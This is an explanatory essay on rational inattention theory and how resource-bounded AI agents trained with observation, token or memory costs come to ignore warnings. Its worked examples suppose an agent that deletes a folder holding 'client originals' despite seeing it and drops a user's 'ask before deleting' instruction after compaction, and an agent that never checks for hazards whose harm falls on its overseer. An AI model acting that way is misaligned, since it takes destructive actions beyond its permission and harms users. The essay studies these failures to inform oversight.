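# Rational inattention and what resource-bounded AI agents learn to ignore

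## Rational inattention and the costs of information in AI agents

Rational inattention is an economic theory in which people have access to more information than they can take in, so they choose what to notice according to what it is worth to them. The macroeconomist Christopher Sims founded the field with a 2003 paper. Economists have since applied it to pricing, hiring, investing and voting.

The theory of rational inattention also fits AI agents, with some adjustment. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over a series of steps. Examples include a robot controller and a language model that runs commands on somebody's computer. Observing, computing and remembering all use limited resources, and designers often train agents to use less. Most of what the agents then leave out doesn't matter, but some of it could be a warning.

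### A glance at the bank balance

Suppose a person's rent goes out tonight, and they need to decide whether to move money from savings to cover it. Their banking app shows the exact balance for free, but few people study it. They glance at the screen, get a rough idea and act. In *Rational Inattention*, a survey of the field, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) also use a bank balance as an example. They suggest that somebody who pays fees when overdrawn might read the number more carefully if it starts with a minus sign.

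The theory describes this scene with four terms. The state is the fact the person doesn't know, here whether the account covers the rent. The prior is the set of probabilities the person assigns to the possible states before looking. The signal is the information the person gets from the glance, and it can be wrong. The payoff is what the person gets from each action in each state.

Economists had models of imperfect information long before Sims, but as his former student Lars Peter Hansen explains in *Hansen’s Reflection in Memoriam of Christopher A. Sims* (Hansen, 2026), these usually took the signal as given. The modeller decided what people could see, then worked out what they would do. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), a person's actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel of limited capacity, but the person chooses what goes through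 it. Part of the appeal, according to *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006), was that people react slowly and erratically to economic news they could easily look up, and a single limit on processing might explain this more simply than existing models did.

Strictly speaking, the 2003 paper set a cap on information and not a price. The two are close relatives, because a cap implies a price: the extra payoff that one more unit of capacity would bring. Much of the later work starts from the price directly, and has the agent maximise

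expected payoff − κ × information processed.

Here κ is the price of attention, the payoff that the agent gives up for each unit of information. Economists often write it as λ, as *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) does. When κ is zero, the agent learns everything that would help it choose, but when κ is positive, it may leave some uncertainty unresolved because it would give up more payoff to resolve it than it would gain.

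### Measuring information in nats

To define a cost of information, Sims needed a unit to measure it in. He took one from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures uncertainty by entropy: H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible states, where p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If there is a 50% chance that the account covers the rent, the entropy is 0.693 nats, or one bit.

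If the glance gives the right answer nine times in ten, whichever state is true, the odds move from 50-50 to 90-10 and their entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. This reduction of 0.368 nats is the mutual information between the state and the signal, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average.

Is the glance worth it? Say the right action pays 10, the wrong one pays 0, and attention costs 5 per nat. Acting without looking pays 5 on average. The glance raises that to 9 and costs 1.84, which leaves 7.16. A careful reading that settles the matter raises it to 10 but costs 3.47, which leaves 6.53. So the glance wins, and a person who sticks to it will get the rent wrong one month in ten. The theory doesn't treat this as a lapse. The errors are part of the best available plan. (With every possible kind of glance on offer, and not just these options,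 the best choice follows a version of the logit formula from statistics.)

Two properties of mutual information matter for AI agents. The first is that it has little to do with length, so a four-page bank statement and the single word "overdrawn" can carry the same amount of information about whether the rent can be paid. The second is that it counts only information that affects what the agent does. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) built the theory into machine-learning agents in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, and they point out that if an agent's action doesn't depend on an observation, the mutual information between the two is zero, and so is the information cost.

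Sims also warned against applying the measure too broadly. If the odds beforehand are even, running a clinical trial and stepping outside to see if it's raining each yield one bit, but the trial takes far more time and money. Bits are a sensible unit for the effort of processing information that is already at hand but a poor one for the effort of gathering it, and AI agents have to do both.

### Where AI agents pay for information

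AI agents can face information constraints in at least five places. Only one of these constraints, a limit on the bits a policy may use, applies to mutual information in Sims's sense. The others apply to observations, tokens or memory.

The simplest information cost is a penalty for each observation. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, the program usually receives a fresh observation at every step without penalty. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent instead decides at each step what to do and whether to measure the result. In one test world, a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 each time it checks its position. When it doesn't check, it relies on its own estimate. The designers set the penalty,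 and because it is subtracted from the reward, the agent learns over time to measure less and estimate more.

Sometimes the penalty for gathering information comes from the environment and isn't set by a designer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, studied a health app that decides when to send people an intervention and when to survey them about how they are doing. The survey may itself have a bad effect later on, which the agent has to learn.

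Language-model agents also give something up when they gather information. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a model a data file in an unknown format and a question about its contents. The model could answer, run code, or test one feature of the format, such as which character separates the columns. Each test or code run multiplied the final reward by a discount factor that the researchers had chosen. Some agents only read about the discounts in the prompt, while others also trained on the discounted reward. In ordinary use, gathering information instead runs up fees, takes time and tries the user's patience.

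The limit on bits is the closest match to Sims's model. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) trained agents to collect as much reward as possible while using, on average, no more than a fixed number of bits from their observations per episode. The designer sets the limit, and the training procedure adjusts a penalty per bit until the agent stays within it. This penalty is Sims's implied price. In effect, only information the agent couldn't predict from the previous step counts toward the limit. This changes how the agent acts as well as what it perceives. A driving agent that is short of bits doesn't overtake and keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, since tailgating takes close watching.

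Other penalties apply to the length of a model's reasoning. Many language models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers who want shorter thinking can subtract a small amount from the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test of a plain length penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the average response to a set of school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. These averages imply that the mean reward rose from about 0.15 to about 0.21, because the smaller length penalty outweighed the loss from solving a third fewer problems.

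Shortening reasoning need not reduce accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) put most of the penalty on the reasoning steps that contributed least to the right answer. Reasoning became 56.3% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 4.3%. The results come from different set-ups, so they aren't a clean comparison, but they show that much of the reasoning can be cut without losing accuracy, and that a flat penalty per token can also remove useful reasoning.

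Context space is also scarce because a language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job exceeds it. The scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, then has to shorten the record. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how the company's model Claude writes a summary to replace older turns, either when the developer requests it or when the conversation reaches a token count the developer has set. In the testing framework of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the default trigger is 90% of the window. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a blunter method, which removes old tool results by rule before the prompt reaches the model. OpenAI also offers compaction, but its compressed record is opaque by design, so a person can't read it to check what was kept.

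In all these cases the developer or the provider sets the limit, and the scaffold imposes it while the agent runs. The same usually holds for compression of the key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new token. The cache takes up more chip memory as the text grows, so whoever operates the model may store it less precisely or discard parts of it. Unlike compaction, this doesn't change the transcript, so a human reader can still see every word even though the model can no longer make full use of them.

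How well the theory applies to an agent depends on whether the agent trains against an information cost or only has it imposed. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect rational inattention to work best for decisions that people make repeatedly, because repetition lets them learn what is worth noticing. Training gives an agent that kind of repetition. But when a fixed rule shrinks an agent's context, the person who wrote the rule, rather than the agent, made any choice about what to lose.

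### The other meaning of "attention"

In work on language models, "attention" usually refers to a mechanism inside the model. Nearly all language models are transformers, whose attention layers compute, for each token, a set of weights that determine how much other tokens contribute to its processing. The number of these relationships between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, as The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* notes. Longer texts therefore use more of the operator's computing time, but increasing an attention weight doesn't automatically lower the model's payoff.

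Attention in Sims's sense is how much an agent's action varies with the state. A model could put large attention weights on the words of a warning and still do exactly what it would have done without them, in which case its attention to the warning in Sims's sense would be zero. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) draws a formal connection between the two kinds of attention, but similar equations don't make an attention weight a measure of what the agent responds to.

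### How a signal goes missing

An agent has a blind spot when it systematically fails to acquire, retain, or act on a whole class of signals.

The file-reading task of Ding and colleagues gives a mild example of failing to acquire information. An agent that assumes commas separate the columns, and skips the test to avoid the discount, gets a wrong answer when the file uses semicolons. An agent that empties a folder without first listing its contents takes the same kind of risk, but may delete somebody's work.

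An agent can fail to retain information over a long session. A user might begin with "ask before deleting anything". This is a side constraint, an instruction on how the agent may do the task, and it stays in force throughout. If the scaffold compacts the conversation hours later, the summary may list the files changed and the tests still to run but leave out the instruction. Anthropic advises developers to write their own summarisation prompt when the default summary drops something needed in a later turn.

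In the remaining case, the agent still has the signal in its context when it deletes everything. It listed the folder, and the output included a directory named "client originals".

The basic theory can model inattention only as a failure to acquire information. An optimal agent never incurs the cost of distinguishing two signals that lead to the same action, so it never learns something and then ignores it. Mu and colleagues relax this by separating the cost of taking in an observation from the cost of using it to choose an action. If the first cost is low and the second is high, an agent could perceive a good deal and use little of it. A language model that deletes the client's originals may be doing something like that, or it may just be making a mistake, and we can't tell which from the deletion alone.

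### Harmless and harmful neglect

Most of the information an agent ignores is harmless to ignore, and ignoring some of it helps. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system in a car. Its camera may deliver millions of bits, but the system needs only the few that describe the car's position in its lane. Discarding the rest also makes an agent more robust, because if it ignores 99.9% of the bits, corrupting one at random will rarely change what it does.

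If the reward depends only on the car's position in the lane, detecting a child at the edge of the road is worth no more to the agent than detecting a litter bin. In rational inattention theory, a signal's value is what it adds to the agent's own payoff. But a safety-relevant signal, one that should make the agent stop, ask or act differently to avoid harm or respect a limit, often matters because of its consequences for somebody else, such as the child or the owner of the files. Unless the designer has included that harm in the reward, ignoring the signal saves processing capacity without reducing the agent's reward. Predictable information takes less capacity to process, but that doesn't help here, because a warning tends to be something the agent failed to predict.

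Even with a well-chosen reward, an agent still has to work out what to attend to in unfamiliar situations. Maćkowiak and colleagues observe that drivers know where to look for traffic signs and which ones to follow closely. They doubt that these drivers would quickly work out what to look at if the car in front punctured a tyre and spun out of control.

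## What an optimally inattentive agent ignores

An agent with limited attention ignores some warnings even when its prior matches how often each state occurs and we judge it by its own payoffs. When attention uses enough of its resources, it ignores every warning of a given kind. A wrong prior, or payoffs that leave out what the overseer cares about, would add more blind spots.

### The choice rule

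Write μ(ω) for the prior probability of state ω and u(a,ω) for the payoff from action a in that state. The agent chooses P(a|ω), the probability of taking each action in each state. Averaging over the states gives P(a), which is how often it takes the action overall. It maximises

Σ μ(ω) P(a|ω) u(a,ω) − κ I(a;ω),

summed over all actions and states. The mutual information between action and state is

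I(a;ω) = Σ μ(ω) P(a|ω) ln [P(a|ω) / P(a)].

This formulation leaves out signals. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) proves that the solution is the same without them. An optimal agent doesn't learn distinctions it won't act on, so each action corresponds to exactly one signal and carries the same information about the state as that signal. The paper also shows that if the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each with a cost, the expected total cost is proportional to the mutual information.

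The solution takes a few lines to derive. Suppose the agent raises P(a|ω) slightly. Per unit of prior probability on ω, its expected payoff rises by u(a,ω) and its information cost rises by κ ln [P(a|ω)/P(a)]. (P(a) shifts too, but the extra terms cancel.) The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so more of one action means less of another. At the best plan no such swap helps, which means that within a state every action in use has the same net gain. Call that gain ρ(ω):

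u(a,ω) − κ ln [P(a|ω) / P(a)] = ρ(ω).

Solving for the choice probability gives

P(a|ω) = P(a) exp[(u(a,ω) − ρ(ω)) / κ].

Adding up over the actions must give one, and this pins down ρ(ω):

exp[ρ(ω)/κ] = Σ P(b) exp[u(b,ω)/κ], summed over all actions b.

Putting that back in gives Matějka and McKay's choice rule:

P(a|ω) = P(a) exp[u(a,ω)/κ] / Σ P(b) exp[u(b,ω)/κ].

This is the logit formula with a weight P(a) on each action. The exponential term makes actions with higher payoffs in the actual state more likely, and the weight makes the agent's usual actions more likely. When κ is close to zero, the agent nearly always picks the best action. As κ rises, the weights matter more. Only the ratio of payoffs to κ matters, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving κ.

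If the agent cannot distinguish the actions beforehand, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to ordinary logit. Otherwise the agent also chooses the weights as part of its plan, and it can set some of them to zero.

### How an action drops out

The choice rule doesn't determine the weights. Dean (2022) points out in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* that an agent that always takes the same action satisfies the rule, whichever action that is.

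Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, supplied what was missing. A plan that follows the choice rule is optimal if and only if, for every available action b,

Σ μ(ω) exp[u(b,ω)/κ] / Σ P(a) exp[u(a,ω)/κ] ≤ 1,

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. For every action the agent does take, the left side equals exactly one. These actions form its consideration set.

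For each state, the fraction compares b's payoff with how well the agent already does there, on an exponential scale. The condition averages these fractions using the prior. An action is worth adding if its payoff is high in states where the current plan does badly and those states are likely enough. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, interprets the logarithm of this average as the marginal benefit of giving the action more probability. At the optimum, this benefit is zero for actions the agent uses and zero or negative for the rest. Engh also extends the result from finite lists of actions to continuous choices, such as a steering angle.

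The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm uses the same average to compute the weights. It starts with any positive weights, multiplies each by its action's average, and repeats. If an action's average settles below one, its weight shrinks towards zero.

### A one-in-a-hundred hazard

Suppose a hazard is present 1% of the time. An agent scores 1 for proceeding when the way is safe, −10 for proceeding when it isn't, and 0 for stopping. An agent that always proceeds averages 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so proceeding is the sensible default, but the agent still has to decide whether to look out for the hazard.

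If the agent always proceeds, the condition for never stopping becomes

0.99 exp(−1/κ) + 0.01 exp(10/κ) ≤ 1.

This holds once κ reaches about 2.96. Below that, the agent sometimes stops, and the equality condition for both actions gives the weights. The choice rule then gives the error rates:

| Price of attention κ | Hazards missed | Needless stops when safe | Share of stops that meet a real hazard |
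|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28% | 0.59% | 63% |
| 2 | 26% | 1.1% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 0.80% | 33% |
| 2.96 or more | 100% | 0% | – |

At κ = 1 the agent is good at spotting hazards. At κ = 2 it misses a quarter of them, even under the best available plan. That plan earns 0.953, and subtracting 0.051 for information leaves 0.902, slightly more than the 0.89 from never looking.

Ordinary logit with equal weights would, at κ = 3, stop in 97% of hazardous cases and 42% of safe ones. Its choices get noisier as κ rises, but every action keeps a positive probability. The inattentive agent at κ = 3 never stops, even when the hazard is present, because the choice rule multiplies each action's term by its weight, and the weight on stopping is zero.

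At κ = 3, adding even an occasional alarm to the plan of always proceeding would make the agent worse off. The best possible alarm would be right 28% of the time. Stopping would then avoid a loss of 10 in 28% of cases and give up a gain of 1 in the others, for an average benefit of 2.12 per alarm. But acquiring the information behind each alarm would reduce the agent's payoff by at least 2.15. Making alarms rarer doesn't help, because it shrinks the total benefit and the total reduction in payoff in the same proportion.

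The agent starts ignoring rarer hazards at a lower κ. The cut-off falls from 2.96 at a probability of 1% to about 2.35 at 0.5% and about 1.63 at 0.1%. This decline is fairly slow because the cut-off depends on the probability mainly through its logarithm. Severity matters more. Doubling the harm of the 1% hazard from 10 to 20 raises the cut-off to about 7.8. A hazard half as likely and twice as harmful as the original has the same expected loss, but the agent keeps watching for it until κ reaches about 5.7. An optimal agent therefore ignores a rare hazard only if the harm is too small, at that probability, to justify the attention needed to detect it.

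### When there are more than two options

In some problems, an agent considers an action only if it clears a simple threshold. In one that Dean works through, exactly one option is good, and the threshold applies to each option's prior probability of being good. Suppose one of five components is faulty, with prior probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a repair agent earns 1 for replacing the right one and nothing otherwise. At κ = 0.5, Dean's formula puts the threshold at about 9.6%. The agent therefore considers the first three components and learns nothing about the other two, even though there is a 10% chance that one of them is faulty. Whichever of the three it replaces, it is right 71% of the time.

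In richer problems, Caplin and colleagues note, we can't tell whether an agent will ever take an action by looking at that action alone. Matějka and McKay give an example with a red bus, a blue bus and a train. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, which pays 1, or slow, which pays 0. The train always pays ½, so all three have the same expected payoff. But if one bus tends to be fast when the other is slow, the traveller does best to concentrate on finding the faster bus and may never take the train. With a correlation of −0.4 between the buses, both are slow 15% of the time, and the train would then be the best choice. If κ = 0.4, the traveller still never takes it.

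Adding an option can also lead the agent to choose an action it had neglected. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between a certain payoff of ½ and a gamble that pays 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. If that state is unlikely enough, the agent takes the certain payoff without checking which state it is in. Now add a third action that pays a large amount in the likely state and loses as much in the unlikely one. This gives the agent good reason to use a signal about the state that it had ignored, and if it learns that it is in the unlikely state, the gamble is its best choice. Ordinary logit can't produce this, because adding an option there never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

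All this assumes that the agent knows its options and what each would yield in each state. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) separates inattention to the state from inattention to the options themselves. Somebody choosing health insurance may misjudge their future medical costs, or may misunderstand which plan has the better coverage. Better forecasts help with the first problem, and clearer plan descriptions help with the second. Likewise, an AI agent that never stops may be ignoring hazards because detecting them takes too much attention, or it may have missed that it was allowed to stop.

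### Preparing for rare events

The agent in the hazard example can look for danger just before it acts. In an emergency there may be no time for that, and the outcome depends on whether somebody worked out a response beforehand. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011) modelled this kind of preparation in *Inattention to Rare Events*.

Their agent makes a plan today for two possible regimes tomorrow: normal times and a rare event. Each regime has a best action that the agent doesn't know exactly, and its loss grows with the square of its error. It has a fixed capacity of C bits to divide between the two. Every bit it spends on a regime cuts the variance of its error there to a quarter. As long as both regimes get some attention, the best division satisfies

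probability of rare event × expected loss there = probability of normal times × expected loss there.

If the rare event is a thousand times less likely than normal times, the expected loss from acting badly is a thousand times larger in the rare event than in normal times. If mistakes in the rare event did more harm, the agent would give it more attention, but the ratio would stay the same. Good performance in normal times is therefore weak evidence of good performance in an emergency.

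The hazard example follows roughly the same pattern while the agent is still watching. At κ = 1, the agent misses 2.9% of hazards that occur 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.28% of hazards that occur 1% of the time.

Here too, the agent can ignore the rare event completely. Suppose mistakes are equally harmful in both regimes, the agent starts out equally uncertain about both, and the odds of the rare event are one to a thousand. With less than about 5 bits of capacity, the agent devotes all of it to normal times. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt call such agents "consciously unprepared" in the published version of the paper, *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018).

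Preparing for normal times could help much in an emergency only if the right actions in the two were strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, knowing exactly what to do in normal times removes only a quarter of the variance in the right action for an emergency.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's main illustration is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, workers needed to vent a reactor, but the emergency manual had no instructions for doing it without electricity. They improvised, and by the time the venting seemed to be working, it was too late to prevent an explosion. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt argue that the disaster was unlikely but not unthinkable. An earthquake in the year 869 had sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region, and somebody had raised this at a 2009 safety meeting attended by officials from the plant's owner.

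The empty page in the manual could reflect optimal inattention or negligence, and we can't tell from the case which it was. The model shows that people can leave a page empty even when they allocate their attention as well as they could, given the losses they expect to bear.

The social planner in the model can't give agents extra capacity and can only move their attention from one regime to the other. If agents bear all their own losses and don't affect one another, the planner would change nothing, so being badly prepared for rare events is efficient.

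Limited liability can lead a company to give a rare event less attention than a planner who counts the whole loss would. The company's losses stop at a cap, and society bears the rest. Because the company is less prepared for the rare event, its losses reach the cap more often there than in normal times. The cap therefore weakens its reason to prepare for the rare event more than its reason to prepare for normal times. The proof requires that the cap isn't too generous to the company and that the company would be less certain about the rare event even without the cap.

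Agents may also prepare less for a rare event when others prepare less. If each agent wants to match what the others do, thinking about the event brings less benefit when nobody else is thinking about it. Whether a planner would want more preparation depends on the details. More careful planning makes the agents' average action fit the circumstances better, which can raise everyone's payoff, but it also makes that average vary more with circumstances, so it is harder for each agent to predict and match.

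### How much depends on Shannon's cost

Mutual information is only one way to measure the cost of attention, and some of these results depend on it more than others.

Complete neglect can also be optimal under many other attention cost functions. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, study costs that depend on how far each signal moves the agent's beliefs, as measured by any strictly convex function. The argument about alarms still works when that function is smooth. The gain and the cost of a rare alarm both grow in proportion to how often it sounds, so if the cost of attention is high enough, the agent pays no attention at all. The choice of function changes only how high that cost must be.

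An agent with a fixed cap on information and only one hazard to watch would use all its capacity on that hazard, however rare, because using capacity it already has carries no penalty. It would ignore the hazard completely only if something else competed for its attention, as normal times do in the rare-events model.

With Shannon's cost, an agent never becomes completely certain of anything it wasn't certain of at the start, because the marginal cost of removing the last doubt rises without limit. So even at low κ, the agent misses a few hazards. *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) generalises the cost with a parameter α, where α = 1 is Shannon's case. When α is above 1, the marginal cost of removing the last doubt is finite, and an agent with enough at stake learns some events with certainty.

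But Csaba also finds that agents with a higher α drop actions from consideration sooner. In the hazard example, an agent with α = 2 catches every hazard at κ = 0.54 and none at κ = 0.56. (These values of κ aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the same plan has a higher attention cost when α is higher.) An overseer who saw this agent catch every hazard in testing would have no sign that a slightly higher κ would make it catch none.

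Shannon's cost also ignores how similar two states look. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) illustrates this with a screen of 100 red and blue balls. A person can accept a bet that wins if most are blue and loses the same amount if most are red. The number of red balls is 40, 49, 51 or 60, with equal probability. Under Shannon's cost, the person is as likely to accept with 49 red balls as with 40, because the payoffs are identical and distinguishing the two would waste attention. In practice, 49 is much harder to tell from 51 than 40 is from 60, and experiments show that people's choices reflect this.

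Walker-Jones proposes a cost that allows some questions to be harder than others. With this cost, making an option more valuable can lower the chance that the agent picks it. Matějka and McKay proved that with Shannon's cost, if one option improves and the others stay the same, the agent never picks it less often.

The Shannon model has no notion of similarity, which is a serious limitation for hazards. At κ = 2, the Shannon agent misses 26% of hazards whether they are obvious or well hidden, provided they do the same harm. A real agent would presumably miss more of the hidden ones, so testing it only on obvious hazards would overstate how many it catches.

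Merging states that have the same payoffs leaves behaviour unchanged, a property that Caplin and colleagues (2017) call invariance under compression. Suppose there are ten kinds of hazard, each with a probability of 0.1%, and stopping deals with all of them. The Shannon agent treats them as a single 1% hazard and keeps watching until κ reaches 2.96. Now suppose that each kind needs its own remedy, which gives a payoff of 0 if that hazard is present or the way is safe, but still leaves a loss of 10 if one of the other nine is present. The agent then neglects all ten once κ passes about 1.63. A general-purpose "stop" can therefore keep an agent watching for hazards that it would otherwise ignore. The benefit would be smaller if the ten kinds looked so different that recognising each one required separate attention.

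## When the agent's beliefs or incentives are wrong

An agent can make the best use of its attention, given its own beliefs and incentives, and still fail the person responsible for it. It may lose less from a missed warning than that person does, or it may be wrong about what is worth noticing.

### A gap in payoffs

The agent in the hazard example loses 10 if it proceeds into a hazard that is present 1% of the time, and it stops looking once κ reaches 2.96. Suppose the same hazard costs the overseer 50, and that the two agree about everything else, including the price of attention. With the overseer's payoffs, the condition for never stopping becomes

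0.99 exp(−1/κ) + 0.01 exp(50/κ) ≤ 1,

which holds only once κ reaches about 41. Anywhere between 2.96 and 41, the agent never stops, although the overseer would pay for it to look.

| Price of attention κ | Hazards the agent misses | Misses under the overseer's best plan | Needless stops under the overseer's best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | under 0.001% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 100% | under 0.001% | 2.6% |
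| 10 | 100% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 38% | 11% |
| 41 or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At κ = 3, the agent always proceeds, which gives the overseer an average of 0.49 per decision. The overseer's best plan would yield 0.86 after subtracting the cost of the information.

The harm is five times as large, but the cut-off is about fourteen times as high. Information is worth most when the choice is close, and a larger harm makes this choice closer. Always proceeding gives the overseer 0.99 minus a hundredth of the harm, which falls to zero when the harm is 99, and the cut-off rises without limit as the harm approaches that value. So a designer who sets the penalty somewhat too low can produce an agent that is blind over a much wider range than the size of the mistake would suggest.

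### When inattention is efficient

A designer could close the gap by charging the agent the missing 40. The agent would still miss some hazards, but only those the overseer would also choose to miss at that price. The payoffs cause the problem in this example, and inattention makes it worse.

Angeletos and Sastry (2025), in *Inattentive Economies*, reach a similar conclusion about whole economies. They start from the first welfare theorem, which implies that in competitive markets where people can trade and insure everything, nobody can gain from a different allocation without somebody else losing. They then add attention costs and ask whether a planner could do better. The planner can't remove people's cognitive limits and counts attention costs as real costs, but can tell people what to buy and what to notice, and can replace prices with other messages.

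The theorem holds, however inattentive people are, if attention costs satisfy a condition called invariance, which Angeletos and Sastry define in a 2021 draft. A cost is invariant if the cost of any signal about prices always stays the same when we relabel the prices, rescale them, or merge some that the signal doesn't distinguish. Shannon's cost meets this condition because it doesn't depend on how similar two states look. If people find prices of 3 and 4 harder to tell apart than 3 and 5, their cost isn't invariant.

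Without invariance, one person's behaviour can make it harder or easier for others to be attentive, which Angeletos and Sastry call a cognitive externality. Their example is a market for coconuts whose supply varies. Attentive buyers respond strongly to price, so small price changes are enough to clear the market. When buyers' signals capture only half the variance in price, the price has to swing twice as widely. Attention therefore steadies prices. If small differences are hard to perceive, this makes prices harder for other buyers to read, and people are more attentive than is efficient. If volatile prices are harder to follow, attentive buyers make prices easier for others to read, and people are not attentive enough.

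A market can fail the condition and still be efficient, because these effects can cancel out. Angeletos and Sastry prove that the market is inefficient if a single way of simplifying prices would lower everyone's attention costs, provided prices vary and people attend to them at least a little. They also think the problem matters in practice, since laboratory experiments often contradict Shannon's cost. AI agents that read one another's logs could have a similar problem, because an agent that reports every routine step makes an unusual line harder for the others to find.

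The theorem offers little reassurance about the hazard example, because no price there makes the agent account for the overseer's extra loss. It also depends on treating attention costs as real. Angeletos and Sastry contrast this with work by the economist Xavier Gabaix and others, which compares inattentive markets with what fully attentive people would do and leaves out the cost of attention. For an AI agent, the right comparison depends on where κ comes from. If looking takes a user's time or expensive computation, the overseer should count it. But if κ is a penalty that a designer added in training to make answers shorter, the agent may be limiting its attention even though looking would take little time or computation.

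### Errors that hide their own evidence

Suppose the payoffs agree, but the agent thinks the hazard occurs 0.1% of the time when the true rate is 1%. At κ = 2 it never looks, whereas an agent with the right prior would catch 74% of hazards. The agent could correct its prior by counting hazards, but that prior leads it to expect too little benefit from looking for them.

Schwartzstein (2014), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, models this trap. A person learns to predict an outcome from two variables. They always notice one, but notice the other only while they think the probability that it helps to predict the outcome is above some threshold. If their belief starts below the threshold, they don't record the variable, so nothing they remember can change their mind. Schwartzstein proves in a 2009 draft that the person eventually either always notices the variable or never does. The weaker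 their initial belief that it helps, or the busier they are, the more likely they are to end up never noticing it.

Neglecting one variable can also distort what a person believes about the one they do notice. In Schwartzstein's example, everybody is friendly at play and unfriendly at work. A student meets professors mostly at work (25% of all encounters, compared with 10% at play) and other people mostly at play (40%, compared with 25% at work). A student who ignores the setting finds professors friendly 29% of the time and others 62% of the time, and concludes that professors are unfriendly people.

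In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) ask more generally when people discover that their model of the world is wrong. They assume that attention costs next to nothing, so people ignore only information that looks useless to them. What a person notices is sufficient if

best expected payoff given what they notice = best expected payoff given all the data,

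where the person's own model, right or wrong, supplies both expectations. The person notices no more than this requires. Their error then comes to light if the ratio

P(noticed data | their model) / P(noticed data | true model)

falls towards zero as data accumulate. (Strictly, its limit inferior must be zero with positive probability.) Otherwise the error is "attentionally stable". The formula uses only the noticed data, and the person's mistaken model decided what those would be.

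One of their examples is a patient who takes a useless cold medicine. Say half of all colds clear up quickly, with or without it, but the patient is certain that only 20% do without it. A quick recovery is worth 10, and the medicine costs 2. To find out how well the medicine works, the patient tracks the colds they treat and correctly learns that half of them clear up quickly. The medicine then seems to improve the odds by 30 percentage points, worth 3 per cold, so the patient keeps buying it. They could also learn from untreated colds, including other people's. If 10 out of 20 of those cleared up quickly, that result would be about 87 times as likely under the true rate of 50% as under the patient's 20%. But the patient doesn't count untreated colds because they think they already know how many clear up quickly.

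People notice some of their errors because they were already tracking the relevant data for another reason. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues discuss a bagel seller, studied by the economist Steven Levitt, who set sensible quantities but poor prices. The seller's profits will differ from what they expect if they misjudge demand at the price they charge, but not if they misjudge demand at a price they never charge. Levitt found the pricing mistake in the seller's own data.

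The agent that underestimates the hazard could discover its mistake in the same way. It expects to average 0.989 per decision and gets 0.89, so it would notice the shortfall if it had a reason to keep a running total. But if the harm falls entirely on the overseer, the agent gets 1 every time it proceeds, and its total doesn't reveal the mistake. A difference between the agent's payoffs and the overseer's can therefore keep the agent from correcting a false belief.

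Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find that people tend to keep models that leave something out, but tend to discover the error in models that include too much. Someone who believes that an outcome is impossible, or that a useful clue is uninformative, can go on believing it whatever their goal. Someone who expects an outcome that never happens will eventually notice its absence if they are tracking how often it occurs. An agent that expects a nonexistent hazard is therefore more likely to be corrected than one that has never considered a real hazard.

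Certainty can also keep an agent from correcting its errors. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Esponda and colleagues in which people made repeated predictions and tended to neglect base rates. Those who were told some of the underlying probabilities corrected this error less often than those who had to work them out, apparently because they paid less attention to the feedback. This suggests that giving an agent a correct fact can remove its reason to look at data that would have exposed another mistake.

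The model takes selective attention to an extreme. An agent that gave the truth even a tiny probability would eventually find it, because in the model it can freely attend to anything that might prove useful. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues treat giving the truth zero probability as a stand-in for cases where looking takes a little effort. They also concede that people notice some things they weren't looking for, such as a mushroom cloud on the horizon. But in one study they cite, many experienced radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

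### The seaweed farmers

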